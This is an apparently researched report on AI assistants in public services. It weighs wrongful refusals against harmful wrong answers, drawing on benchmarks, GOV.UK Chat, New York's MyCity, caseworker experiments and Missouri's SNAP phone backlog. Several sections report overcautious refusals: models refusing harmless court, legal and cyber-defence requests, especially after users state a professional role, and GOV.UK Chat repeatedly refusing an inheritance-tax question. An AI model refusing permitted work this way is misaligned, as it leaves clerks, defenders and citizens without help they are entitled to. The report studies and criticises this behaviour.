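A low refusal rate means few wrongful refusals, but it partly reflects guessing. The models answered from memory, without searching GOV.UK, and Majithia and colleagues found that they hardly ever replied that they did not know. In one example from the Open Data Institute, a British research body that worked on the benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly stated that a court order was essential to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate.

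The researchers also automatically scored the questions for toxicity and bias. Toxicity scores were very low, rising above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 only when a question mentioned violence or crime. Bias scores were generally high. Of the ten questions with the highest scores, three were about workplace discrimination. The others concerned age or, more often, named a country such as Ukraine, Morocco or Jamaica, and asked for harmless advice about immigration or welfare. Majithia and colleagues found nothing harmful in any of the ten and disregarded the scores.

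The scorer's results suggest that if a deployer used a similar tool as a guardrail, people asking about discrimination or their immigration status could be among the first to be refused. The average refusal rate across all citizen questions would barely reflect this. The scorer blocked nothing, so its results are not evidence that any assistant refuses these questions.

### When users explain who they are

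Officials have more reason than most citizens to ask about crime and violence, and it seems natural for them to explain their job first. With some models, that explanation makes a refusal more likely.

Kucherenko and colleagues studied refusals of legitimate questions in criminal law. Courts may be unable to send confidential files to an outside company, so the researchers tested four models small enough to run on a court's own machines: Llama 3.1, Gemma 4, Qwen 3 and Apertus, a Swiss model. They gave each model 1,000 harmless OR-Bench prompts about subjects such as violence, sex and illegal activity, first without any introduction and then with one in which the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or legal counsel at a national supreme court. They adapted the supreme court wording from prompts that a real court uses.

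Stating a legal role significantly increased refusals by Llama, Gemma and Apertus. Qwen refused only 21 of the 1,000 prompts without an introduction, and adding one made little difference. Gemma and Apertus refused more often after a polite statement of a legal role than after being told, in a jailbreak, that their usual restrictions did not apply.

The next test used the facts sections of 200 real criminal judgments from the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, divided into 1,652 paragraphs. The models had to extract the key information in three languages, with and without the supreme court role. The table shows the percentage of paragraphs refused.

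| Language and role | Llama 3.1 8B | Apertus 8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no role | 18.8 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| English, court role | 69.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| French, no role | 12.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| French, court role | 23.4 | 19.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| German, no role | 25.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| German, court role | 28.5 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A clerk using Llama 3.1 in English would be refused help with more than two thirds of the paragraphs after stating a role, while a clerk using Gemma or Qwen would notice little difference. The effect also varied by language. Llama's refusals rose by about 50 percentage points in English but only 3 in German, and Apertus's refusal rate changed sharply only in French. A court that tested its assistant in only one language could therefore miss a serious problem in another.

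Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and the newer Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 have near-zero refusal rates, which suggests that the problem is avoidable. The published judgments may also be milder than the confidential files that courts handle. Kucherenko and colleagues do not establish why the role matters. They suggest that safety training already brings models close to refusing prompts on these subjects, and that a claim of authority makes them refuse some.

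Some models also refuse legitimate requests from people defending computer systems. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a competition in which American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them overall. Refusal rates were highest for system hardening (closing weaknesses before an attacker finds them), at 43.8%, and for analysing malicious software, at 34.3%. The models refused no requests about reading system logs, a task that involves little attack-related vocabulary.

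The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students stated that they had authorisation, for example by saying they were on the defending team, and 11.6% of other requests. The statement itself, rather than any greater risk in the requests that included it, probably accounts for much of the gap, because the rate fell to 13.7% when Campbell and colleagues reworded the same requests to remove the statement. They suspect that the models had learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, because attackers make them too.

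The 12.2% rate counts generic advice without usable detail as well as open refusals. This broad definition suits a public service, where vague advice can leave a question unanswered without openly refusing it, but it makes the rate hard to compare with those from judges that define refusal more strictly.

Some context reduces refusals. *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests models on harmless spoken questions, found that adding a written description of the background lowered the average refusal rate for every model. Different developer instructions also produced noticeably different rates, though not in a consistent direction. A deployer that writes "you are assisting a fraud investigator" into its instructions should test the assistant with and without that sentence.

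### Why a small error rate can block many people

A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate questions may sound accurate enough. How it performs in service depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose that an assistant receives 1,000,000 questions, each from a different person, and that 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 99% of the harmful ones and blocks 1% of the rest:

- harmful requests caught: 100 × 0.99 = 99
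- legitimate questions blocked: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- wrongful blocks for each harmful request caught: 9,999 ÷ 99 = 101

The filter wrongly blocks about 101 people for each harmful request it catches, and 99% of its blocks are mistakes. On a test set of 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, the same filter would catch 495 harmful prompts and block 5 harmless ones, so its makers could accurately report that 99% of its blocks were correct.

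In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* is the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* is the share of legitimate requests it blocks, then

wrongful blocks per catch = *f*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*c* × *p*)

When harmful requests are rare, reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few harmful requests. In the example, cutting *f* from 1% to 0.1% reduces the ratio from 101 to about 10, while raising *c* from 99% to 100% reduces it only to 100.

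The ratio also changes a lot with *p*, which a deployer may not have measured. The GOV.UK Chat pilots recorded about one jailbreak attempt for every 52 questions. At that rate, the filter in the example would wrongly block about one person for every two attempts it caught. But the share of seriously harmful requests in everyday use could be much lower, because the pilots may have attracted people who wanted to test the system, and many jailbreak attempts would cause little harm if they succeeded.

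Using several filters in a row increases wrongful refusals. If a question has to pass three independent checks and each wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate questions, almost 3% of them will fail at least one check. Whether 101 wrongful blocks are too many depends on what the harmful request would have led to and on what happens to the people turned away.

### Where wrongful refusals gather

Wrongful refusals in which the assistant misjudges danger seem to be most common in subjects that safety training and filters are meant to restrict, such as crime, violence, sex, weapons and computer security. In a public service, a clerk summarising an assault or a social worker with an abuse file is therefore much more likely to be wrongly refused than someone renewing a driving licence. Stating a professional role can make a wrongful refusal even more likely, and refusal rates may also differ between social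 groups.

An overall refusal rate can hide a much higher rate on sensitive subjects. Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 legitimate questions, of which 97,000 are routine and 3,000 are on sensitive subjects. If it refuses 0.5% of the routine questions and 20% of the sensitive ones, it wrongly refuses 485 routine questions and 600 sensitive ones. The overall rate is only about 1.1%, even though the assistant refuses one in five sensitive questions. These numbers are invented, but 20% is well within the range researchers have found for some models and tasks.

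Refusal rates on benchmarks do not carry over to citizens' real questions. Benchmarks such as OR-Bench consist entirely of prompts chosen because they look dangerous, so their refusal rates are likely to be far too high for a typical mix of questions about tax and benefits. They may not even predict refusals on real documents about the same subjects. In the criminal-law study, Gemma refused significantly more OR-Bench prompts when the user claimed a legal role, but with the same claim it refused only 0.1% of the court paragraphs.

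Logs of real conversations are a better guide to everyday use, but the users in the public logs are unlike the people who contact a benefits office. Kireyev's data include general traffic from 2024 and 2025 on WildChat, a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their conversations. Three OpenAI models refused between 1.9% and 5.7% of the time in that traffic, including justified refusals. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found a refusal rate under 1% in its own WildChat sample and about 2.5% in another collection of chats, so estimates vary even for the same source. As a sign of how WildChat's users differ, between 39% and 82% of opening messages in the general traffic, depending on the model, triggered at least a faint signal from an automatic content checker.

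CitizenQuery-UK has more realistic subjects, but it tests models on their own. Those models declined fewer than 2% of its questions, whereas GOV.UK Chat left 12% of in-scope questions unanswered. The two sets of questions differ, but the size of the gap suggests that most unanswered questions in a working public service may be due to the search, scope rules and guardrails around the model, which none of these benchmarks test.

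## What counts as a harmful output in a public service

An answer is harmful if a refusal would have left people better off, whether or not the answer is correct. A deployer therefore has to estimate what people would have done without an answer. Some would open the official page and find the right rule. Others would phone, ask a commercial chatbot, guess or give up.

Suppose a claimant asks whether £20,000 of savings affects a benefit, and the assistant wrongly answers that it doesn't. If the claimant would otherwise have read the official page, the answer caused the harm. If the claimant already believed that savings didn't count and would have acted on that belief anyway, a refusal would have changed little. An accurate answer can also cause harm, for example by helping a violent man find the refuge where his former partner is staying.

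Deployers rarely learn what happened to a particular user. So besides marking an answer right or wrong, an evaluator has to judge what a typical person would probably lose by relying on it, and compare that with what the same person would probably lose after a refusal.

### Four kinds of harm

Wrong advice on entitlements or duties includes false statements, such as a wrong deadline, and omissions that change what a rule means for the person asking. The user usually bears the loss, but an employer or landlord who gets wrong advice may pass it on to somebody else.

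Content that helps someone do harm includes instructions for forging a payslip or hiding income from investigators. Refusing to provide it prevents only the harm that the person could not have done with information from elsewhere. An assistant that draws on published guidance can reveal little that isn't already public.

Disclosure of personal data is a small risk in GOV.UK Chat, which has no access to users' records. The risk is much greater in an AI assistant that processes case files for officials. If it includes a witness's address in a letter to the accused, nobody can undo the disclosure.

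Abusive or biased replies include insults and answers that treat a foreign-born claimant as a likely cheat. A less complete answer for one group is both biased and wrong advice. An evaluator can find this kind of bias only by asking the same question on behalf of different people.

In a benefits assistant, wrong advice is likely to cause most of the harm because it can occur in any ordinary conversation. People had asked GOV.UK Chat about 15,000 questions by its official launch. If all of them were in scope and the assistant did as well as in GDS's pilots, about 1,300 answers were flawed. Most were probably harmless, but if one in 50 cost somebody money, that would be 26 people in seven weeks. By contrast, no jailbreak attempt in the pilots succeeded. However, one serious leak of personal data could outweigh many small mistakes about tax.

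Safety tests mostly measure whether a model will help someone do harm, so a model could pass every standard one and still give people the wrong rules on food assistance. A list of dangerous requests works for almost any model in any country, but a test of benefits advice needs local experts and goes out of date when the law changes. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, built a test of 770 questions about food assistance in California, and two experts had to confirm each answer. They warn that the test may need updating because a recent federal law removed many immigrant groups from the programme.

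### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners with local rules. The city promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of its web pages. In March 2024 two newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, published their tests of the chatbot. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that the bot wrongly said businesses could take workers' tips and refuse cash. When the journalists asked about housing, it replied, "No, landlords are not required to accept tenants on rental assistance." Quartz noted that the city's own website described such discrimination as illegal since 2008, with some exceptions.

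Tenants and workers stood to lose most from these errors, although they had not asked the questions. A landlord who wants to turn away a tenant has little reason to double-check an answer that permits it. If the bot had refused to answer, the landlord might have found the correct rule on the city's website, or might have turned the tenant away regardless. The bot's answer would have made the tenant worse off only in the first case.

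Mayor Eric Adams kept the bot online while staff worked on it. The city added a more prominent notice telling users to check the links and not to treat the responses as legal or professional advice. The Markup then asked the bot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, and it answered yes. At a panel that March, the city's commissioner for small business, Kevin Kim, had said that government must not "lose that kind of trust even one time".

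The city later corrected some answers and seemed to limit which questions the bot would answer, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). In January 2026, looking for budget savings, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the bot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by February 4.

MyCity is good evidence that an official assistant can contradict its own government's published rules, but weaker evidence of harm. Neither of these two articles by The Markup identifies a business owner who acted on a wrong answer, or a tenant or worker who was harmed as a result. The journalists also chose their questions to test the bot, so the results don't show how often ordinary users get wrong answers.

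### The childcare limit that GOV.UK Chat left out

GOV.UK Chat had a similar problem when it officially launched in May 2026, though the error was subtler. Under Britain's Tax-Free Childcare scheme, the government adds up to £2,000 a year for each child, or £4,000 for a disabled child, to what working parents pay for childcare, according to Hampshire County Council's *Other government support with childcare costs*. A parent loses this money if they expect their adjusted net income (income after deductions such as some pension contributions) to be over £100,000.

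The Times reported an exchange in which someone asked the assistant what would happen to their eligibility if their income rose by £1,000 from £99,000. According to Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation*, the assistant replied that they would remain eligible because the scheme had no upper income limit affecting them at that level. It neither mentioned the threshold nor asked for the details needed to apply it. Horton (2026) reports in *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* that the Times story drew on concerns raised by Dan Neidle, a tax expert, and also included examples of wrong guidance on capital gains tax.

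The government rejected the criticism. DSIT told National Technology News that the assistant had responded appropriately to Neidle's questions (*UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*). DSIT has a point about the conclusion, since the parent might have remained eligible. The rule excludes only people with incomes above £100,000, and £99,000 plus £1,000 is exactly £100,000.

But the parent needed to know that the limit existed. Someone who believes there is no limit may accept a small bonus that takes them over it. CASE's *Childcare support could be substantially improved without substantial Government cost* (2026), which reports research from a London School of Economics centre, notes that a family then loses all of its Tax-Free Childcare and the 30 hours of funded childcare for working parents. Losing Tax-Free Childcare alone could cost a family with two children £4,000 a year.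 After a refusal, the parent might have found the limit on GOV.UK and paid more into a pension to stay below it. The government also encouraged people to ask about this subject. GDS's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) lists childcare support for new parents among the topics on which the assistant had proved particularly helpful.

Other testers found omissions too. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British tax body, asked whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to give back a winter heating payment. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the assistant began with a confident no, although the charge depends on total income and other earnings could take the person over the £35,000 threshold. The assistant then suggested checking, but a hurried reader might stop at the first line. It also said that someone giving a house to their sister would owe no capital gains tax,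 which is wrong in some circumstances because the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value. LITRG's small sample suggested that accuracy on tax was below the 90% that GDS reported across all topics.

GOV.UK Chat gave a misleading answer about tax on a gift but was overcautious about inheritance tax. When a writer at the consumer group Which? asked how to reduce inheritance tax, the assistant repeatedly refused to answer, even after she reworded the question. It was not reliably more cautious about the questions it was most likely to get wrong.

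### Right and wrong suggestions in Los Angeles

Gosciak and colleagues measured how people's decisions change when they see a right or wrong answer, which none of these cases shows. Their randomized experiment involved 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who had about four years of experience on average. The caseworkers help people apply for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the American food assistance scheme, but do not decide who gets it.

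Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP. The researchers made the questions hard by basing them on mistakes that auditors find in real cases. A control group of 31 caseworkers saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each one. The researchers had generated these suggestions in advance and set the share of correct suggestions at one of ten levels, from 53% to 100%.

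| Share of suggestions that were correct | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Caseworkers with suggestions averaged 70% overall. Even poor chatbots helped on average, because the caseworkers got half of the questions wrong without them. The control group is a rough stand-in for people an assistant refuses to help, so the 21-point gap is an estimate of how much accuracy these caseworkers would have lost if the assistant had refused.

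Wrong suggestions, however, made caseworkers considerably less accurate. On the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, accuracy was 38% without a suggestion, 73% with a correct one and about 20% with a wrong one. On the easy questions, which at least three quarters of the control group answered correctly, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two thirds. Many caseworkers would have got those questions right without a suggestion, so for them a wrong one was worse than a refusal.

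These results give a rough idea of how many errors are tolerable. Across the 35 questions, a correct suggestion added 35 percentage points and a wrong one took away 18. If *p* is the share of suggestions that are wrong, the chatbot improves accuracy on average when

35 × (1 − *p*) > 18 × *p*

which means that *p* must be below about 66%. On the easy questions, a correct suggestion could add at most 25 points, while a wrong one took away about 50, so the limit is at most a third. An assistant should therefore need stronger evidence before it answers a question that its users can usually answer themselves. This calculation treats every question as equally important, which they are not when one concerns a family's whole food budget and another a minor form.

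The caseworkers also left a lot of good advice unused. On hard questions, those who saw only correct suggestions got 65% right, compared with 22% for the control group, but they would have scored 100% by following every suggestion. Gosciak and colleagues consider unused correct advice a much bigger problem than wrong advice as chatbots improve. Both problems probably arose because the caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. Their ratings of a chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its real accuracy (*r* = 0.04), and they reported following about 70% of suggestions whatever the quality.

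The experiment probably overstates both effects. The researchers asked caseworkers not to use Google or other tools. In an office, a caseworker without a chatbot's answer could look up the rule, and one with a wrong answer could check it. The researchers also chose the most helpful correct suggestions and the most plausible wrong ones. Nava, a company that took part in the study, built a real chatbot for this work. It scored 85% on multiple-choice questions but 76% on open-ended versions of some of them. The study did not measure whether any client gained or lost benefits.

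### Trust in an official name

Citizens generally know less about benefit rules than caseworkers do, and they may also trust an answer more because it comes from the government. GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that some users in the first trial of GOV.UK Chat underestimated or dismissed the risk of errors because of the credibility of the GOV.UK name. GDS's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that in later research, some users thought answers could not be inaccurate because the information came from GOV.UK, and others were sure they would spot any mistake. The crown logo also made the tool seem trustworthy.

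GDS responded by making the assistant look different from the main website and showing its warnings one at a time, with a choice between "I understand" and "tell me more". After these changes, the share of research participants who understood that the assistant could give inaccurate information rose substantially, but only to just under 80%. The comparison is inexact because GDS had earlier asked the question slightly differently.

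People who understand a warning may still not check the answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on how people handle AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice just as readily when they saw the standard notice that it can make mistakes. Source links worked better because they make checking easier, but they can reassure people who never open them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, a 2025 experiment, found that participants trusted answers more when they had citations, but those who checked the citations tended to trust the answers less.

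An official voice can make people more careful. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, tested four chatbot styles with 61 community health workers in rural India. On questions with clear answers, the workers accepted 90% of the wrong advice from a bot that told friendly stories about fellow workers, 56% from a neutral bot and 9% from one that wrote in the formal voice of the health department. Some said the official style made them slow down and compare the advice with what they already knew. The 9% appears to be one acceptance out of 11, so it is imprecise, but the gap was also large on ambiguous questions.

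Unlike these workers, a citizen asking about an unfamiliar benefit has no training to compare the advice with. Tone may also matter separately from the official name. GDS made GOV.UK Chat informal, with an avatar and an emoji in its welcome message, partly to signal that the tool was experimental. If the Indian results apply elsewhere, that friendliness could make people less careful while the government's name still gives them confidence. Nobody seems to have tested the combination, and Blanchard and colleagues describe the effect of an organisation's branding as understudied.

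*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people stop trusting an assistant that keeps making mistakes. Participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, which in most of the experiments was an AI assistant. Depending on the group, the assistant argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the conversations before the last one. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded people in the last conversation.

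When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on good assistants more than bad ones. The always-right assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers found no overall advantage for an assistant with a good record. The assistants had instructions to argue for a position, which probably made them more persuasive than a benefits assistant that simply gets a rule wrong. But a benefits claimant often gets no feedback, or gets it months later in a decision letter.

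### From a wrong answer to a loss

A wrong answer causes a loss only if somebody believes it, acts on it and doesn't discover the mistake in time. Belief alone may not change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that participants rated AI advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, yet made similar charitable donations whether they had talked to an AI, a person or nobody. But a claimant with rent to pay has more reason to act on advice than a participant deciding on a donation.

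Suppose a benefit gives claimants one month to challenge a decision. A claimant receives a decision letter on March 1 and asks an assistant how long she has. It wrongly answers three months. She waits for a letter from her doctor, sends the challenge on April 20 and learns she is too late, so she loses £600 she would have won.

Now suppose that 100 people in her position get the same wrong answer:

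- 80 believe it.
- 40 of those decide to wait beyond the real deadline.
- 15 of those 40 notice the correct date in time, on the decision letter or the linked page.
- The other 25 miss the deadline and lose £600 each, or £15,000 in total.

Not all of that loss counts as harm from the assistant. If it had refused to answer, perhaps 10 of the 100 would have missed the deadline anyway because they could not find the date or gave up looking. They would have lost £6,000. The wrong answers therefore did £9,000 of harm compared with refusals, or £90 each. In general,

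harm per wrong answer = (*b* × *a* × *u* − *m*) × *L*

where *b* is the share of people who believe the answer, *a* is the share of believers who act on it, *u* is the share of those who do not catch the error in time, *m* is the share who would have suffered the loss after a refusal, and *L* is the loss. In the example, this is (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.625 − 0.1) × £600 = £90.

The deployer can reduce the harm without making the assistant more accurate. If a clearer link to the official page raised the number of people who notice the date from 15 to 25, then 15 would miss the deadline and the harm per wrong answer would fall from £90 to £30. The real values are hard to find. Blanchard and colleagues note that nearly all the studies they reviewed measured whether people relied on an answer, but few directly measured whether people doubted it.

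An error about eligibility is also harder to catch when the assistant wrongly tells someone that she does not qualify. A person wrongly told that she qualifies for a benefit will usually apply and be rejected. She wastes time and may miss other help, but she finds out about the error. If the department pays her by mistake, she may find out only when it asks for the money back. A person wrongly told that she does not qualify will probably never apply, so she gets no decision letter that could correct the mistake, and the deployer's records show only that the assistant answered her question.

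## What a refusal costs the person refused

If an assistant refuses to answer someone's question about a benefit, she may never apply, just like someone wrongly told that she does not qualify. Or she may find the answer elsewhere in two minutes and lose almost nothing. The harm depends mainly on what she tries next and whether it works.

Scholars of public administration have studied similar obstacles for years, including confusing letters, long forms and missed appointments. They call what these obstacles demand of people administrative burden. Herd and Moynihan, two American policy scholars, developed the idea in their book *Administrative Burden* (2018). Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, summarize its three parts:

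- Learning costs are the effort of finding out what a programme offers, what its rules are and whether they apply to you.
- Compliance costs are the time and money that go into forms, documents, journeys and appointments.
- Psychological costs are stress, stigma and the loss of control over one's own affairs.

### One refused question

Suppose a woman applies for food assistance and misses the phone call for her interview. She asks the agency's assistant, "I missed my interview. How do I book another one?" The assistant has a rule against discussing individual cases, so it replies that it cannot help with her application. This refusal is wrongful because the answer is the same for everybody and is on the agency's website.

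The refusal first raises her learning costs, because she has to find the page herself and may not know that the agency allows a second interview. If she cannot find the page, she has to phone, perhaps from work and on a prepaid plan, which is a compliance cost. Meanwhile, she worries about how to pay for food. If the refusal sounds like a reprimand, she may also feel that she has done something wrong and be slower to ask again.

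These harms can make each other worse. Someone who doesn't know the deadline has less reason to phone today, and someone who dreads the call will put it off. If either misses the deadline, they have to start again with a new application.

There is some evidence that the effort of learning about programmes and the psychological burden of taking part keep people out of them. Jo and colleagues cite earlier research on SNAP, the American food assistance scheme. About half of the eligible people studied wrongly believed they did not qualify, and 27% of people who probably qualified but did not take part mentioned stigma. An assistant's refusal leaves in place a mistaken belief about eligibility that a good answer could correct.

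### What applicants expect from AI help

Jo and colleagues interviewed ten SNAP applicants who had each been rejected at least once. During an hour-long video call, the participants described their dealings with the programme, read a simulated rejection letter and questioned a prototype assistant. The researchers had built the assistant on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and given it a SNAP policy manual to answer from.

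The participants expected the chatbot to help in three ways. One said she would choose it because "I don't have to sit on the phone for an hour on hold". Others liked being able to ask as many questions as they wanted without imposing on anyone or feeling watched. Participants also thought it could explain why an application had failed and help with an appeal or a new application.

The participants also expected new burdens. One would have phoned the office to ask whether it was safe to give the assistant a case number, though she regularly emailed the same kind of information to caseworkers. Some would have checked the assistant's answers on the website or by phone, which would use up part of the time saved. Five of the ten accepted what it told them without checking.

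If an assistant does save people this trouble, anyone it refuses loses that saving as well as the minutes they spent typing. But the study recorded opinions of a prototype and did not measure whether anybody spent less time on an application or received a benefit. The participants came from a Reddit forum about food stamps, rated their own digital skills at 4 out of 5 on average, and mostly had degrees. Other applicants might find a chatbot harder to use and a refusal harder to recover from.

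### Jammed phone lines in Missouri

Most refusals leave the user with a telephone number. Its value depends on whether anyone answers, and in Missouri very often nobody did.

SNAP applicants must complete an interview. Federal rules normally require the state to schedule it, but Missouri's Department of Social Services had a waiver that let it tell applicants to phone in instead. The department's computer system automatically denied any application if the interview had not been completed within 30 days, no matter how many times the applicant had called.

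In *Holmes v. Knodell*, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri reported that callers who reached staff in July 2023 had waited more than fifty minutes on average. The system turned away 64,053 calls to the interview line that month. Of the calls that entered the interview queue, 32% ended with the caller hanging up before anyone answered.

When the phone queue exceeded a set length, the system estimated the caller's wait and added a margin, which was two hours in May 2023. If the total ran past closing time, the system played a recording and ended the call. The centre closed at 6 p.m., so a caller at 2 p.m. with an estimated wait of just over two hours would be cut off. In the first half of 2023, the centre routinely began turning callers away by 2 p.m.

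In early 2023 the department changed the recording to list alternatives such as the website, online chat and local offices, instead of asking people to call back later. It then began describing these calls as "redirected" rather than "deflected", but the callers still could not reach anyone to interview them. A deployer that renamed its refusals as referrals would likewise report fewer refusals, but users still would not get the help they asked for.

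Mary Holmes, the first plaintiff, had throat cancer and a lung disease, and she had no internet access or reliable transport. She paid a relative to drive her to a local office in January 2022, where staff accepted her application but would not interview her. Three days later she phoned, heard that 472 people were ahead of her and waited two hours without reaching anyone. The next day there were 692 people ahead of her, and she waited an hour and 37 minutes. The department denied her application in February for failing to complete the interview.

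Denise Davis, another plaintiff, applied three times. After her third application, she tried about fifteen times to get an interview by phone. She also tried the department's online chat twice, and both times it sent her back to the phone line, which didn't help her. The chat offered a way to book appointments, but the whole state had only fifteen telephone slots an hour, shared between SNAP applicants and everyone else who needed to speak to the department.

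The department did not dispute that Holmes and Davis were eligible, and it approved both after they went to court. Many others may have been in their position. In 2023 the department denied almost 60,000 applications and renewals because of a missing interview. In July of that year, these procedural denials, which are based on a missed step rather than on eligibility, made up more than half of all denials.

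In May 2024 the court ruled that Missouri had violated federal SNAP law, the Americans with Disabilities Act, and the constitutional right to due process. Due process requires a state to follow fair procedures before it takes away someone's property. Since the Supreme Court decided *Goldberg v. Kelly* in 1970, American courts have treated benefits as property for this purpose if the law entitles the person to them.

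To decide which procedures were fair, the court applied a test from another Supreme Court case, *Mathews v. Eldridge*, weighing the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure and the government's interest. It rated the applicants' interest as high because losing SNAP means losing food. It found a high risk of error because the department denied people without giving them a realistic chance of an interview. The court did not find Missouri's limited budget persuasive, since the federal government pays for all the benefits and at least half of the administrative costs. The court also held that the department acted arbitrarily by denying every application that had no interview by day 30, regardless of the applicant's efforts to get one.

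The ruling concerned people who had lost a benefit, and a refused question is usually several steps away from that, so the ruling doesn't make every refusal by an assistant a constitutional problem. It would be more relevant if a state made its assistant the main way to complete a required part of an application and then denied benefits to people the assistant had refused to help.

A year later, in May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri, in *Holmes v. Bax* (2025), found "no progress". In March 2025 the phone system had turned away 50,488 calls to the interview line, and the department had rejected 48.22% of applications solely for a missing interview. The Missouri Independent's *Missouri is still illegally denying food assistance despite court order* put that figure at 56% and reported that plaintiffs had used up prepaid phone minutes on hold while they had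 little to eat.

The court ordered the department to work towards two targets: 90% of callers should wait no more than 20 minutes, and no more than 20% of applications should fail for lack of an interview. It also forbade the department to deny applicants for a missed interview if they had made reasonable attempts. Applicants meet that standard if the phone system turned them away more than once or if they twice waited on hold for more than 15 minutes. A benefits agency could protect users of an AI assistant similarly by logging when the assistant refuses a question about a required step and extending the person's deadline.

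Missouri's SNAP applicants were still struggling in late 2026, though not necessarily because of phone problems. *As holidays approach, more Missourians are applying for SNAP* (Cunningham, 2026) reported that applications were rising while approvals fell, and that advocates suspected added paperwork was keeping eligible people out.

### How abandoned calls return

Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026) argue in *Due Process on Hold* that SNAP applicants who hang up can't be assumed to be gone for good, because they need the interview and have nowhere else to get it. Erlang-A, a standard formula for staffing call centres, makes that assumption about everyone who hangs up. It often holds for an ordinary business, whose callers may give up or buy from someone else.

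The model of the Missouri call centres includes what callers do after they leave the queue. Some who hang up try again within hours, some after several days, and some never, so a backlog causes some of the calls on later days. Of those who speak to a worker, some complete their enrolment and return months later to renew it. Others have to call back, for example after finding a missing payslip.

When a call centre is permanently overloaded, the model gives a simple result for the number of people it loses. Let *λ* be the number of new applicants who start calling each day, and let *k* be the number the centre can enrol each day in the long run, after allowing for the time that renewals take. Then

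people lost for good each day = *λ* − *k*

and

people on hold = (*λ* − *k*) ÷ *a*

where *a* is the rate at which people on hold give up for good. Suppose that 600 new applicants start calling each day and the centre can enrol 440. Every day, 160 people must eventually give up, because there is no other way out of the system. If callers became half as likely to give up for good, the queue would be twice as long and the centre would still lose 160 people a day. Persistence can help one caller get through ahead of another, but it does not increase the number who get through.

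In the model, if an assistant's refusals send ten new applicants a day to a jammed line, ten more people a day will give up for good. Some of them may never have used the assistant, because a person it refused might get through in their place. A study of the assistant's own users would miss those losses.

Daw and colleagues fitted the model to call-centre data from the court case. One centre received about 2,930 calls a day, but they estimated that only about 620 came from new applicants and the rest from people calling back or renewing. The centre had 52 staff. Using the model, they estimated that it would need 194 to bring the average wait below one minute, compared with 125 under Erlang-A. The gap between the two methods varied a lot, and at one of the other centres both gave 58 staff.

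Shorter calls could also reduce waits. The department wanted waits under two minutes and had estimated that it needed at least 150 more workers. In the model, the department could reach that target with no extra staff if calls took 75% less time, or with 50 extra staff if they took half as long. An assistant could help by answering simple questions before people phone, but it could not conduct the interviews, because federal rules reserve much of that work for qualified public employees.

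The share of callers who redial is partly an assumption. The court data don't identify individual callers, so the researchers inferred redialling from patterns in daily call volumes and from the plaintiffs' accounts. They also tried a range of values for how many people give up for good. The direction of the result is more reliable than the staffing numbers.

Callers also redial the Canada Revenue Agency, which handles tax and many benefits. The agency's *Update on contact centres for the 2026 tax-filing season* (2026) reports 25 to 32 million calls a year from roughly 16 to 17 million callers, and attributes the repeat calls to high demand.

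### Getting through and getting a right answer in Canada

Reaching a person is only useful if that person knows the answer. The Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) tested whether callers could reach an agent and whether agents answered correctly. The agency received more than 32 million calls in the 2024–25 financial year, and just over 10 million of them reached an agent. It aimed to answer 65% of calls within 15 minutes, but managed 18% over the year and 5% in June 2025.

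Between February and May 2025, the auditors made 167 calls with general questions of the kind a public assistant is supposed to handle. The calls took 50 minutes on average, including about 33 minutes waiting for an agent.

| Subject of the question | Accurate answers | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 17% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 31% |

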